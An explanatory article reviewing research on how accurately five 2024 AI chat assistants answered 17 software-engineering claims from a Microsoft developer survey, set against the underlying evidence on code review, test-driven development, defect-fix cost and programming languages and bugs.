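# How accurately AI assistants answer claims about software engineering, judged by research and expert consensus

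## Beliefs about software development and the research that tests them

Software engineering is the work of designing, building, testing and maintaining computer programs, usually in teams and often over many years. Software engineers hold general beliefs about what makes software good, such as that code review catches mistakes or that some programming languages lead to fewer bugs than others. Researchers have been stating and testing such beliefs since the 1960s. Developers can now also ask an AI assistant, a chat product built on a large language model, whether these beliefs are true. A small body of research compares the assistants' answers with what studies have found or with what experts accept. Study findings and expert opinion do not always agree.

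### Claims that data can test

An empirical claim about software development is a general statement that data could support or contradict. One example is "test-driven development improves quality". In test-driven development, a programmer writes an automated test before the code that has to pass it, and repeats this in short cycles. Another is "the longer a defect stays in a system, the more effort it takes to fix", where a defect is a mistake in the program or its design.

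Researchers can test a claim with a controlled experiment, in which developers do set tasks with and without a practice. Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, ran 12 of these with 411 participants from companies and universities. They compared test-driven development with a method that has the same short cycles but in which developers write the tests after the code. They measured quality as the percentage of the researchers' own tests that the finished program passed. Participants, who were new to test-driven development, did slightly worse with it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Earlier reviews had mostly favoured the practice, and Santos and colleagues suspect that much of the conflict comes from what it was compared with. Many older studies compared it with the "waterfall" model, which has no short cycles,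 so the cycles may have produced the benefit. When developers claim that test-driven development is better, they usually don't say what they are comparing it with.

Researchers can also mine project histories, searching the code changes, bug reports, time logs and other records that real projects leave behind. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the claim about late fixes this way in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They set a demanding threshold, counting a fix as "very much" harder only if the effort in a later phase exceeded the sum for all earlier phases. In the great majority of their comparisons, the time to fix an issue did not rise significantly with delay. These records come from real work rather than laboratory tasks, but nobody assigned the defects at random to early or late repair. All 171 projects also used the same development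 method, which was promoted by the employer of two of the study's four authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping and could not by itself have eliminated a large effect.

In a survey, practitioners report what they do or think. Surveys are good evidence of opinion but much weaker evidence of whether the opinion is right. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the good studies on one question, appraise them and combine their findings. They fix the search procedure in advance so that they cannot simply pick the studies whose findings they like.

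### Evidence-based software engineering

Systematic reviews came to software from medicine. In 2004 Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen, in *Evidence-based Software Engineering*, proposed that the field adopt an approach doctors had begun using a decade earlier, after studies showed that experts' clinical judgement compared badly with systematic reviews. Software had a similar problem. According to Durham University's introductory website *Evidence-Based Software Engineering*, consultants and experts in the 1980s and 1990s recommended many methods and tools based largely on opinion.

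The stated goal is to combine the best current research evidence with practical experience and human values when people decide how to develop and maintain software. Kitchenham and colleagues adapted five steps from medicine:

1. Turn the need for information into a question that research could answer.
2. Find the best evidence.
3. Appraise its validity, the size of the effect and its usefulness in practice.
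4. Combine the result with professional expertise and the circumstances of the people affected.
5. Review how well the first four steps went.

They also described two ways software engineering differs from medicine. The results of a design method depend on the skill of the person using it, while a drug works much the same whoever administers it. Because that person knows which method they are using, researchers can't run double-blind trials, the gold standard in medicine. A technique used early in a project also interacts with everything that comes after it, so its effect on the finished product is hard to isolate. They expected evidence to accumulate more easily for testing techniques than for analysis and design.

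Two decades later, systematic reviews are common in the field, according to *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026). Most, however, map which studies exist or summarise findings in words, so many claims have no pooled estimate. Durham University attributes the shortage of statistical reviews to the same dependence on individual skill. *Bridging the Gap* (Matsubara and Conte, 2026) adds that very few reviews grade the strength of their evidence, and describes a persistent feeling among researchers that the results do not reach practitioners.

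### What developers at Microsoft believed

The best-known study of what practitioners believe is *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, a survey by Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016). They chose 16 claims, mostly from published research, that would matter in practice and on which developers were likely to have an informed opinion. They then invited about 2,500 Microsoft developers, testers, program managers and supervisors around the world to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 564 (about 22%) responded. The variance in the table measures how much respondents disagreed with one another.

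| Claim | Mean agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews improve software quality | 4.48 | 0.64 |
| Coding standards help improve software quality | 4.18 | 0.79 |
| More complex code has more defects | 4.00 | 0.93 |
| More experienced programmers produce fewer defects | 3.86 | 0.94 |
| Components with more unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) have fewer customer-found defects | 3.85 | 0.95 |
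| The factors that affect code quality vary from project to project | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Asserts (checks written into the code) improve its quality | 3.78 | 0.89 |
| Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, reduce the defects users find | 3.77 | 0.87 |
| Languages with static typing, such as C#, tend to have fewer bugs than those with dynamic typing, such as Python | 3.75 | 1.02 |
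| Stronger code ownership (fewer people per file) leads to better quality | 3.75 | 1.02 |
| Experience in the project matters more than general experience for avoiding defects | 3.50 | 1.06 |
| Well commented code has fewer defects | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| Merge commits, which join separate lines of work, are buggier than other changes | 3.40 | 0.97 |
| Code quality depends on the programming language | 3.17 | 1.16 |
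| Geographically distributed teams produce code just as good as other teams | 2.86 | 1.07 |
| Fixing defects is riskier than adding new features | 2.63 | 1.08 |

Code review drew the most agreement and the least dispute. Respondents were most divided over programming languages. Those who thought the choice unimportant tended to say that the programmer's skill matters more. Respondents overall tended to disagree that fixing defects is riskier than adding features, reasoning that a fix is usually small and local, although Devanbu and colleagues considered the research supporting that claim fairly strong.

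Scores like these depend on the wording. *Beliefs, Practices, and Personalities of Software Engineers*, by Smith, Bird and Zimmermann, reports a second Microsoft survey from 2016, with 797 responses. Almost half the respondents chose "neutral" on the statement that static typing is "better" than dynamic typing. The reaction may have been milder because the claim was vaguer, because the scale had three points, or because everyone in this sample worked in the United States.

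Devanbu and colleagues also asked respondents to rank a list of possible influences on their opinions, for two claims they felt strongly about. Personal experience came first almost every time, and respondents ranked it 1,033 times in all. Peers came next (674 times), then mentors and managers (499), then articles in industry magazines. Research papers came fifth (257), ahead only of "other". That order matches what practitioners say in interviews. For *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden, who described unwritten know-how passed along in code reviews, in hallway talk and during a newcomer's first weeks. One recalled colleagues adopting a technology because a big company had made it, without asking whether they had that company's problems of scale. Another described code that nobody dared to touch because a very senior developer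 had written it.

Personal experience could still be a good guide if it matched what happens in a developer's own project. Devanbu and colleagues checked this for the claim that distributed teams do equally good work, using an operating system and a web service, each with about 8,000 developers spread over more than 100 buildings in about a dozen countries. People on the operating system tended to reject the claim, while those on the web service tended to accept it. The researchers counted the bug fixes per file in the change history of some 400,000 files in each product. After accounting for file size, number of changes, number of developers and how far one developer dominated the file, they tested whether the number of bug fixes differed when at least 75% of the changes came from a single building, city, region or country.

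It made almost none. The measure they used, Cohen's f², compares how much of the variation in bug fixes a statistical model explains with and without the location variable:

f² = (R²_with − R²_without) / (1 − R²_with)

By convention, an f² of 0.02 is a small effect, and the largest value in either product was 0.0035. Files written mainly in one building had very slightly fewer fixes, while files concentrated in one region or country had very slightly more. The web service team's opinion therefore matched its own data, but the operating system team's did not. An earlier Microsoft study suggests how such a mistake can arise, since developers may correctly remember trouble with distributed components but blame the wrong cause. In that study, components worked on by people in more than one building had 15% more defects, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the number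 of developers involved.

### Five old beliefs and 1,356 developers

The Microsoft project data covered only one claim. Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) tested five in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, taken from a textbook of the field's supposed laws and all formulated between the 1960s and the early 1990s. Their data came from a training course in which 1,356 developers, nearly all from industry, each wrote the same ten small programs between 1995 and 2006 and logged their time and defects. They found support for only one of the five, "quality entails productivity".

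- **Program length matters and the language does not.** On a task where programs in C and C# came out about equally long, the C# developers worked faster and made fewer defects, which contradicts the belief.
- **Object-oriented programming reduces errors.** This is a style that organises a program around bundles of data and the operations on them. Programs in two languages that support it (C# and Visual Basic) had fewer defects than programs in C, which does not. Java programs had about as many as C, and C++ programs had more.
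- **Quality entails productivity.** Developers who made more defects in design and coding also had more left to remove in testing, with a median correlation of about 0.6.
- **Individual performance varies considerably.** Faster developers did not write more defective code, or less.
- **It takes 5,000 hours to make an expert.** Across all tasks, developers with three or more years of experience were neither faster nor less error-prone than the rest, although among Java and C++ users the experienced ones were faster.

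The score of "one in five" is rough. The researchers tested the fourth belief by checking whether speed correlates with defects, but a correlation of zero doesn't show how much developers differ in speed. Support for the third belief is also indirect, because they correlated early defects with late ones and inferred the saving in rework. Participants chose their own language, so the advantage of C# may be partly due to the people who chose it. The programs were also short, mostly statistical exercises of 100 to 200 lines. The findings are good reason to doubt that the four unsupported beliefs hold everywhere, but weaker reason to call them false.

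### Assistants, and two standards of correctness

Brown and Cusati (2024) put the Microsoft survey's claims to five assistants in *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs of LLM-Based Programming Assistants*. They define an assistant as a chat-based system, powered by a large language model, that can help with coding and other software engineering tasks. An assistant's view of a claim can affect a team in two ways. Someone may ask whether to adopt test-driven development or pay for a static analysis tool, and the reply then influences a decision about money and working habits. An assistant that writes code also follows practices of its own, even if nobody asks about them. Brown and Cusati give the example of Devin, announced in 2024 as the first AI software engineer. In its demonstration videos, Devin looked for errors by inserting print statements, a common habit among programmers that research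 discourages in favour of debugging tools.

Testers can judge an assistant's answers against research findings or against expert consensus. Consensus here means what a standard, syllabus, textbook or panel of specialists accepts as correct, whether or not experiments support it. The two can give opposite verdicts, as they do on the claim about late fixes. Menzies and colleagues asked 30 researchers who select papers for two leading conferences to rate the claim, and the median answer was 4 out of 5. Sixteen professional developers gave a median rating of 5 to a close variant, that errors in a system's requirements cost most to fix once the system is in use. Yet nearly every citation for the effect led back to one 1981 textbook and its related works, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. An assistant that affirms the claim is therefore correct according to expert consensus but wrong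 according to the records of those 171 projects.

Research does not automatically win such a conflict. Devanbu and colleagues work through the arithmetic for a surprising result. Suppose a hypothesis has a 25% chance of being true before anyone tests it, and the experiment never misses a real effect but has a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. Of all the positive results, the false ones then make up

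(0.75 × 0.05) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Real experiments do miss effects, which makes the share higher. Where well-founded expert opinion runs against a single small experiment, that opinion is a reason to wait for a second one. The argument has less force against studies that mine hundreds of thousands of files.

Experts can also start from the research. Matsubara and Conte recommend a procedure from health care in which a panel reads the systematic reviews, declares its conflicts of interest, and weighs costs and acceptability alongside the measured effects before making a recommendation. Their worked example, which is partly invented, concerns pair programming, in which two developers write code together. The imaginary panel leaves the decision to each organisation because some will not accept the extra effort. Such a panel judges whether organisations should adopt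 a practice, which is a different question from whether the practice reduces defects, as an experiment might test, so an assistant could be right about one and wrong about the other.

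## Asking five assistants about 17 research claims

Brown and Cusati, of Virginia Tech, studied whether AI assistants agree with published research on software development and what the assistants base their answers on. They call their study a conceptual replication of the Microsoft survey, meaning that it tests the same idea by a different method, with AI assistants answering instead of people. The first version appeared in July 2024. The revised version, from August 2025, is shorter and drops the question of whether the assistants follow the practices they recommend.

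The researchers define the assistants' "beliefs" narrowly. Following a 1991 paper by Hadley on how AI researchers use the term, they count a system as believing a sentence if the sentence is already in its store of information, or if the system could prove it from that store within a given time. They use the word for convenience and say that AI systems cannot really believe anything. In practice, they recorded only the reply each product gave when they asked it once. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a 2023 paper on whether language models have beliefs and how to measure them, lists unreliable self-reporting among the problems. The reply still matters to a developer who wants advice, whether or not the assistant believes it.

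### The claims and the products

Sixteen of the claims came from the Microsoft survey. The researchers added a seventeenth, that debugging tools improve software quality more efficiently than print statements do. A debugging tool lets a programmer pause a running program and look inside it, while print statements are lines added to the code that display values as it runs. The researchers got the idea for this claim from Devin, which used print statements even though it had its own code editor and common development tools. Nobody at Microsoft rated the claim, so it has no human score for comparison.

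The researchers put all 17 claims to five products:

- ChatGPT 3.5, from OpenAI, through its website
- GitHub Copilot Chat, inside the Visual Studio Code editor, which by their account ran on OpenAI's GPT-4
- Gemini 1, from Google, in its online "Basic" version
- Blackbox AI Code Chat, version 2.2.10, online
- Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic, online

ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were not their makers' strongest models at the time. OpenAI already offered GPT-4, and Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models. Brown and Cusati suggest that later studies try more advanced models, such as GPT-4, although by their own description Copilot Chat already used GPT-4.

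The researchers most likely collected the answers between March and July 2024. The first version of the paper gives 2023, which cannot be right for all of them, because Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024. Blackbox AI's reply about code comments also links to a blog post dated 7 February 2024, and the researchers ran Copilot in an early 2024 release of the editor. The revised version gives no date and reports the same totals.

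### From a rating scale to yes or no

The researchers first tried to copy the Microsoft survey exactly, asking each assistant to rate every claim on the same five-point scale. Most assistants wrote an argument for each rating instead of choosing one.

They then turned the claims into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does code quality (defect occurrence) depend on which programming language is used?" They asked each assistant each question once, with no examples to follow and no clarification. If an assistant answered without taking a side, the researchers did not press it. After each answer they asked "How did you arrive at your answer?" to learn what sources the assistant would name.

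The five assistants each answered 17 questions, giving 85 replies. Both researchers first classified every reply separately as yes, no, ambiguous or not applicable. Their agreement was only fair, and they settled their differences through discussion. They counted a reply as ambiguous if it took no clear position, usually because it gave reasons on both sides. No reply ended up as "not applicable".

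On a five-point scale, respondents can agree weakly or strongly, and the Microsoft results showed large differences in strength of agreement between claims. The yes-or-no questions put to the assistants don't capture these differences, so Brown and Cusati only point out similar trends and don't compare the answers directly with the human ratings.

### The results

The table shows every answer, with Y for yes, N for no and A for ambiguous. The second column gives the mean rating from the Microsoft survey.

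| Claim | Microsoft mean | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Blackbox AI | Claude | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews improve quality | 4.48 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| Coding standards improve quality | 4.18 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| More complex code has more defects | 4.00 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| Components with more unit tests have fewer customer-found defects | 3.85 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
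| Factors affecting quality vary between projects | 3.80 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| Asserts improve quality | 3.78 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| Static analysis tools reduce the defects users find | 3.77 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | 5 |
| Quality depends on the programming language | 3.17 | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | 4 |
| Debugging tools are more efficient than print statements | not asked | Y | Y | A | Y | Y | 4 |
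| More experienced programmers produce fewer defects | 3.86 | A | Y | Y | Y | A | 3 |
| Distributed teams produce code just as good as other teams | 2.86 | A | A | Y | Y | Y | 3 |
| Project experience matters more than general experience | 3.50 | N | N | A | Y | Y | 2 |
| Fixing defects is riskier than adding features | 2.63 | N | N | N | Y | Y | 2 |
| Well commented code has fewer defects | 3.40 | A | A | A | A | Y | 1 |
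| Statically typed languages tend to have fewer bugs | 3.75 | A | A | A | A | A | 0 |
| Stronger code ownership leads to better quality | 3.75 | A | A | A | A | A | 0 |
| Merge commits are buggier than other commits | 3.40 | N | N | N | A | A | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 53% | 53% | 59% | 76% | 76% | |

The accuracy in the last row is the number of yes answers divided by 17. Brown and Cusati treat yes as the correct answer to every claim because they consider all of them supported by research, so an assistant that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. An ambiguous answer counts the same as a wrong one.

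The paper's text and table differ slightly. In both versions, the text gives 55 answers that agree with the claims, 9 that disagree and 22 that are ambiguous, which makes 86 answers to 85 questions. The table has 54 yes answers, which brings the total to 85. The accuracy scores also fit 54, so the error does not affect them. With 54, the share of answers that agree is 63.5%, not the 64.7% given in the paper.

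### Where the assistants agreed and where they split

All five assistants answered yes to the same seven claims. Five of these are that a well-known practice improves quality: unit tests, asserts, static analysis tools, coding standards and code reviews. The other two are that complex code has more defects and that the factors affecting quality vary from project to project. These seven claims received 35 of the 54 yes answers.

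No assistant accepted the claims about static typing, code ownership or merge commits. All five gave ambiguous replies about static typing and code ownership, and these ten replies make up nearly half of all the ambiguous ones. A developer who asked about static typing would have received arguments on both sides. On merge commits, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini rejected the claim outright, while Blackbox AI and Claude took no position.

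To find the most disputed claims, the researchers turned the answers into numbers (yes = 1, ambiguous = 2, no = 3) and calculated the variance for each claim:

σ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of assistants, xᵢ is the value of each answer and x̄ is their mean. For the claim that fixing defects is riskier than adding features, the values are 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 0.96, the highest that five answers can produce on this scale. The claim that project experience matters more than general experience comes next at 0.80, followed by the one on programming languages at 0.64. The variance is zero whenever all five answers fall into the same category, as with code review, where every assistant said yes, and static typing, where every assistant gave a noncommittal answer.

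The five assistants differed on only seven of the 17 claims. Either all of them or none of them accepted each of the other ten. Of the seven, ChatGPT and Copilot each accepted two, Gemini accepted three, and Blackbox AI and Claude each accepted six. The gap between 53% and 76% accuracy therefore amounts to four claims. The researchers also asked each assistant each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on another try.

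ChatGPT and Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI models, gave the same category of answer on 15 of the 17 claims. They differed only on programming languages, where Copilot answered no, and on experienced programmers, where ChatGPT's answer was ambiguous. If Copilot was using GPT-4, the newer model was no more accurate on this test. Blackbox AI and Claude also matched each other on 15 claims, and neither gave any of the nine negative answers.

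### Is fixing a defect riskier than adding a feature?

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini answered no to this question, and the other two assistants answered yes. Brown and Cusati count yes as correct, citing an industrial study of risky software changes.

ChatGPT replied that "fixing defects is often perceived as less risky than adding new features". Read literally, this describes what people think and leaves open whether they are right. Gemini answered that a fix is less risky "because you're dealing with existing code". The Microsoft respondents, who also leaned towards no, had reasoned similarly.

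On the other side, Blackbox AI replied that defects are often interconnected, so repairing one can expose others and lead to a chain of further fixes. Claude argued that a new feature is more isolated and has a well-defined scope, which makes it easier to design and test thoroughly.

All of these arguments are plausible. Gemini and Blackbox AI both argued, in effect, from the fact that a fix changes existing code, but they reached opposite conclusions. The claim is about how often each kind of change introduces a new defect, and none of the quoted replies gives a rate. A developer comparing two of these answers could therefore only choose the explanation that sounded better.

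### What an ambiguous answer looked like

The first version of the paper includes all five replies to one question, whether well commented code has fewer defects. The replies are long and similar. ChatGPT listed ways comments help, such as explaining complex algorithms and guiding later changes. It then warned that comments cannot make up for a flawed design and that misleading ones do harm, and concluded that comments are "not a direct or sole factor in reducing defects". Copilot said that comments do not affect how the code runs but can reduce defects indirectly. Gemini first said that comments do not guarantee fewer defects, then concluded that they can contribute significantly to reducing them in the long run.

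Most of these replies address a stronger claim than the one in the question. The original claim describes a tendency, so it can be true even if many well commented programs are full of bugs. Blackbox AI came close to accepting it, writing that such code is "more likely to have fewer defects", but added that good commenting does not directly cause the lower number of defects. The researchers marked that reply as ambiguous. Claude wrote that well commented code "can potentially have fewer defects, but it is not a guarantee", which is if anything weaker, yet they marked it as a yes. If they had marked both replies the same way, Blackbox AI would have finished alone in first place.

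### Did the assistants side with developers or with research?

Brown and Cusati observe that the assistants' answers resemble the developers' opinions. The seven claims that every assistant accepted include the four on which the Microsoft respondents differed least: code reviews, coding standards, static analysis and asserts. The three claims that most divided the assistants had also divided the developers.

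The resemblance between the assistants' answers and the developers' opinions is clearer in the mean ratings, but only for the highest-rated claims. The developers gave a mean rating of at least 3.77 to every claim that all five assistants accepted. Only one other claim, the one on experienced programmers, was rated that highly, and three assistants accepted it. The claims about static typing and code ownership both had a mean of 3.75, and no assistant accepted either, although all five accepted the claim about static analysis tools, which had almost the same mean. Four assistants agreed that quality depends on the programming language, a claim on which the developers were close to neutral.

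The hedging on static typing and ownership may come from how the assistants were trained. Programmers have argued about static typing for decades, and an assistant trained on those arguments may reproduce both sides, or its maker may have trained it to stay out of disputes. The research itself may also be mixed, in which case a hedged answer could be accurate. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no category for an assistant that declines to take a side for good reason.

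The seven unanimous claims also tell us little about where the assistants got their answers. Developers hold those views and the researchers count them as supported by evidence, so an assistant could have picked them up from either. The only two claims that the Microsoft respondents tended to reject are more useful. If the assistants had simply repeated what developers say, they should have rejected both. Three rejected the claim about defect fixing, but none rejected the one about distributed teams, which three accepted and two answered ambiguously. Blackbox AI and Claude were the only assistants to accept both. Their answers could equally reflect a better grasp of the research or a general tendency to agree, since they disagreed with none of the claims.

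### Whether the assistants follow their own advice

In the first version of the study, the researchers also asked the assistants about seven practices that a tool might apply to the code it writes. They asked about print statements too, but left those answers out of the scores. The letters mean the same as before.

| Practice | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Blackbox AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
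| Following coding standards | Y | Y | Y | Y | N |
| Commenting code | Y | Y | N | N | N |
| Using asserts | Y | N | N | N | N |
| Using static analysis tools | N | A | A | Y | N |
| Writing unit tests | A | N | A | N | A |
| Reviewing code | N | N | N | N | N |
| Using debugging tools | N | N | N | N | N |
| Using print statements to debug (not scored) | Y | N | N | N | N |

Only 8 of the 35 scored answers were yes, and half of those concerned coding standards. ChatGPT claimed three practices, the most of any assistant, and Claude claimed none. The text and the table also differ here. The text reports 25 negative answers and 2 ambiguous ones, both from Gemini. The table has 22 negative answers and 5 ambiguous ones, including one each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. The variances the researchers calculated for each assistant match the table.

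In 19 cases, an assistant agreed that a practice improves quality and then said that it did not follow the practice itself. Claude did this most often, in six cases. In the clearest case, ChatGPT agreed that debugging tools are more efficient than print statements, then said that it used print statements instead.

Many of these mismatches have an innocent explanation. Gemini described code review as something people do together, which is how it was usually done. Gemini and Claude both said they could not use a debugger properly because they had no environment to run code in. A chat product of early 2024 might recommend a debugger but be unable to run one, so its "no" would describe the product's features and have little to do with how much weight it gave the research.

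A more basic problem is that some of the answers were wrong or were guesses, which makes them poor evidence of what the assistants do. Claude repeated the same disclaimer in various forms, and once said it did not "have any ability to generate code", although the researchers had chosen it partly because it could. When asked about static analysis, Gemini replied that there was "a good chance" it used such tools in some way, but that only Google could confirm it.

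Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, gives a likely reason. A model's training data is older than the product built on it, so the model has had little chance to learn what that product can do. He was commenting on Anthropic's instructions to Claude Code, its coding tool, which tell it to look up its own documentation whenever a user asks something like "can you do..." or "are you able...". Willison wished that ChatGPT and Anthropic's ordinary chat product would do the same. Such a lookup should prevent mistakes like Claude's denial that it could write code. Documentation describes what a product can do, so it would not show how often a tool adds an assert or a unit test unasked. Finding that out requires observing the tool in use.

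Sorting the replies also added some noise. Copilot said that it does not inherently add comments to code but can include them if instructed, and the researchers marked this as a yes. It gave much the same answer about unit tests and asserts, but they marked those replies as no. All three should count as no if the question was what Copilot does without being told, or as yes if it was what Copilot can do on request.

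The researchers could easily have checked most of these practices directly by giving each assistant some programming tasks, since comments, asserts, unit tests and coding standards are all visible in finished code. Brown and Cusati acknowledge this limit and call for further work on what the assistants do when they write code. Their own study started from this better kind of evidence. They watched Devin work and saw it use print statements even though it had other tools, which no answer about its capabilities would have revealed.

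They also propose a way to get the benefit of a tested practice even if the assistant would not follow it by itself. When a programmer asks an assistant for code, a second program applies the practice to that code before anyone sees it, for example by running a static analysis tool. The programmer then receives either the code with the tool's report or code in which a language model has already repaired the reported faults.

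### No sign of a rerun

The study appeared in 2025 at an academic conference on empirical software engineering in Honolulu, in a track for emerging results. Brown's post about the event, *ESEM 2025 Overview*, lists the same five assistants and 17 claims and mentions no new round of questions. Nobody else seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The scores of 53% to 76% therefore apply to the five assistants as they were in 2024. How current assistants would answer the 17 questions is unknown, including whether they would still decline to take a side on static typing and code ownership.

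## How well the research supports the 17 claims

The accuracy scores of 53% to 76% are based on "yes" being the correct answer to all 17 questions. If the research on a claim is divided, an assistant that hedged may have given a better answer than one that agreed. The reliability of the scores therefore depends on the evidence for each claim, which is much stronger for some claims than for others.

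### What the survey's citations mean

Devanbu and colleagues never declared the claims in their Microsoft survey true. They printed citations beside most of them, but only to point to related work. They also included a few claims for which they knew of no well-established results, such as one about merge commits, which they say they added "opportunistically, to help future research".

The first version of Brown and Cusati's study, *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs and Behaviors of LLM-Based Programming Assistants* (2024), gives at least one source for each of the 16 claims from the Microsoft survey. For the claim about merge commits, it cites a 2023 paper and the survey itself, which asked developers for their opinions and had no data on how buggy merges are.

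Devanbu and colleagues also discussed the evidence for nine of the claims. They thought it was strong for code review, project-specific experience and the risk of fixing defects, but they were much less sure about several claims that developers liked. They found only one published study of coding standards, a case study at one company, which gave little evidence of any benefit. Brown and Cusati cite a 2009 paper by Boogerd and Moonen for the claim that "coding standards improve quality". It is most likely the same study, in which case the key's only source for the claim found little improvement.

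The results on static analysis tools were inconsistent. In one study, the tools were about a third as effective as testing and no cheaper than having people inspect the code, although they were good at catching certain kinds of mistake. In another, they did little better than a statistical forecast based on how the code had been developed. A third study found that they catch different errors from other methods but raise many false alarms. There was little research on asserts.

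The claim that complex code has more defects is hard to test because the many measures of complexity researchers have proposed all rise with file size. A study that finds more bugs in "complex" files may only show that longer files contain more bugs.

### Programming languages and bugs

Brown and Cusati cite the same paper for the claim that quality depends on the programming language and the claim about static typing. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) examined 729 popular projects in 17 languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects' histories contained about 1.5 million commits, or saved changes, by 29,000 people. The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix", and found 566,000 fixes this way. One of the researchers, Devanbu,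 later led the Microsoft survey.

Busy, old and large projects have more bug fixes in any language, so the researchers used a regression model to separate these influences:

log(expected bug fixes) = β₀ + β₁ log(commits) + β₂ log(age) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ log(developers) + β(language)

The last term, the language's coefficient, shows how far the language departs from the average when everything else is equal. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives a multiplier. C++ had a coefficient of 0.23, and e^0.23 is about 1.26, so a project with four bug fixes in an average language would have about five in C++. Haskell's coefficient was −0.23, so the same project would have about three bug fixes in Haskell.

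Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average. The number of commits accounted for 96% of the deviance (a measure of variation used with such models), and the language for 0.6%. Ray and colleagues called the effect of language small and warned that it might come from the kind of person who chooses a particular language.

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, repeated the analysis on the original data and got nearly the same result, with ten languages instead of eleven. They then checked the data and found serious faults:

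- Many files counted as TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types, were really translations of text into human languages. The earliest dated from 2003, years before TypeScript existed.
- Eighteen of the projects were related to Bitcoin and shared commits, so the count included some bugs more than once.
- The largest "JavaScript" project was V8, which is written mostly in C++. Its JavaScript commits were mainly tests for bugs in the C++ code.
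- About 20% of the commits that should have been in the data were missing.

The bug-fix labels were also unreliable. Ten professional developers examined 400 randomly chosen commits, with three judging each one. They decided that 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that 11% of the other commits were bug fixes. One commit mislabelled as a bug fix concerned "infix operators", which contains the letters "fix".

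Berger and colleagues also raised a statistical objection. Testing 16 languages, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% chance of at least one. Cleaning the data reduced the number of languages that differed from eleven to seven, and all the corrections together reduced it to four. C++, Clojure and Haskell differed in every version of the analysis, while the fourth language was Scala or Ruby, depending on the method. The effects also shrank. With the corrected coefficients, the project with four bug fixes would have about 4.7 in C++ and 3.5 in Haskell.

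Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the new analysis had largely confirmed theirs. They argued that its adjustment for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, was too strict. With the milder adjustment they preferred and a 5% cut-off, seven languages in Berger and colleagues' cleaned data still differ from the average. They also pointed out that their 2017 journal version, *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, had already corrected the TypeScript error and replaced the 2014 paper. TypeScript's coefficient was −0.43 in the 2014 paper, the best of any language, but 0.15 and not significant in the 2017 version. Brown and Cusati's key still cites the 2014 version.

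Ray and colleagues nevertheless agreed that the effects are small and may not exist. Berger's group maintained their criticism in a further reply, *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019).

A third team, Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), reanalysed the 2014 data in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*. They used Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible sizes for an effect, instead of significance tests, which give a yes or no. They concluded that the data do not support a simple answer about which languages are more prone to faults. They kept the original bug labels, so their analysis has the same labelling errors.

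Language may make a small difference, but researchers can't measure it reliably with the largest dataset. The two sides agree most clearly that any effect is small, and an assistant that answers "yes" without mentioning its size leaves this out.

### Static typing

In a statically typed language, a tool checks that each value has the right type before the program runs, which prevents errors such as adding a number to a date. The GitHub data are even weaker evidence for this claim than for the one about languages in general. Ray and colleagues sorted the languages into classes by several features at once. The table shows the coefficient for each class, and a negative coefficient means fewer bug fixes than average.

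| Class | Languages | Typing | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Haskell, Scala | Static | −0.25 |
| Functional | Clojure, Erlang | Dynamic | −0.17 |
| Procedural, automatic memory management | C#, Java, Go | Static | −0.06 |
| Scripting, strict about mixing types | Python, Ruby | Dynamic | 0.00 |
| Scripting, lax about mixing types | JavaScript, CoffeeScript, Perl, PHP | Dynamic | 0.04 |
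| Procedural, manual memory management | C, C++, Objective-C | Static | 0.14 |

Statically typed languages are at both ends of the table. Ray and colleagues found an advantage for static typing only among functional languages, which build programs mainly from functions that resemble mathematical ones. Their coefficients imply that statically typed functional languages had about 8% fewer bug fixes than dynamically typed ones (p = 0.034). In the data that Berger and colleagues cleaned, Clojure, which is dynamically typed, had the fewest bug fixes, other things being equal, and C++, which is statically typed, had the most. Berger and colleagues also disputed how the languages had been classified, and when they regrouped them, two of the five results they could compare changed in statistical significance.

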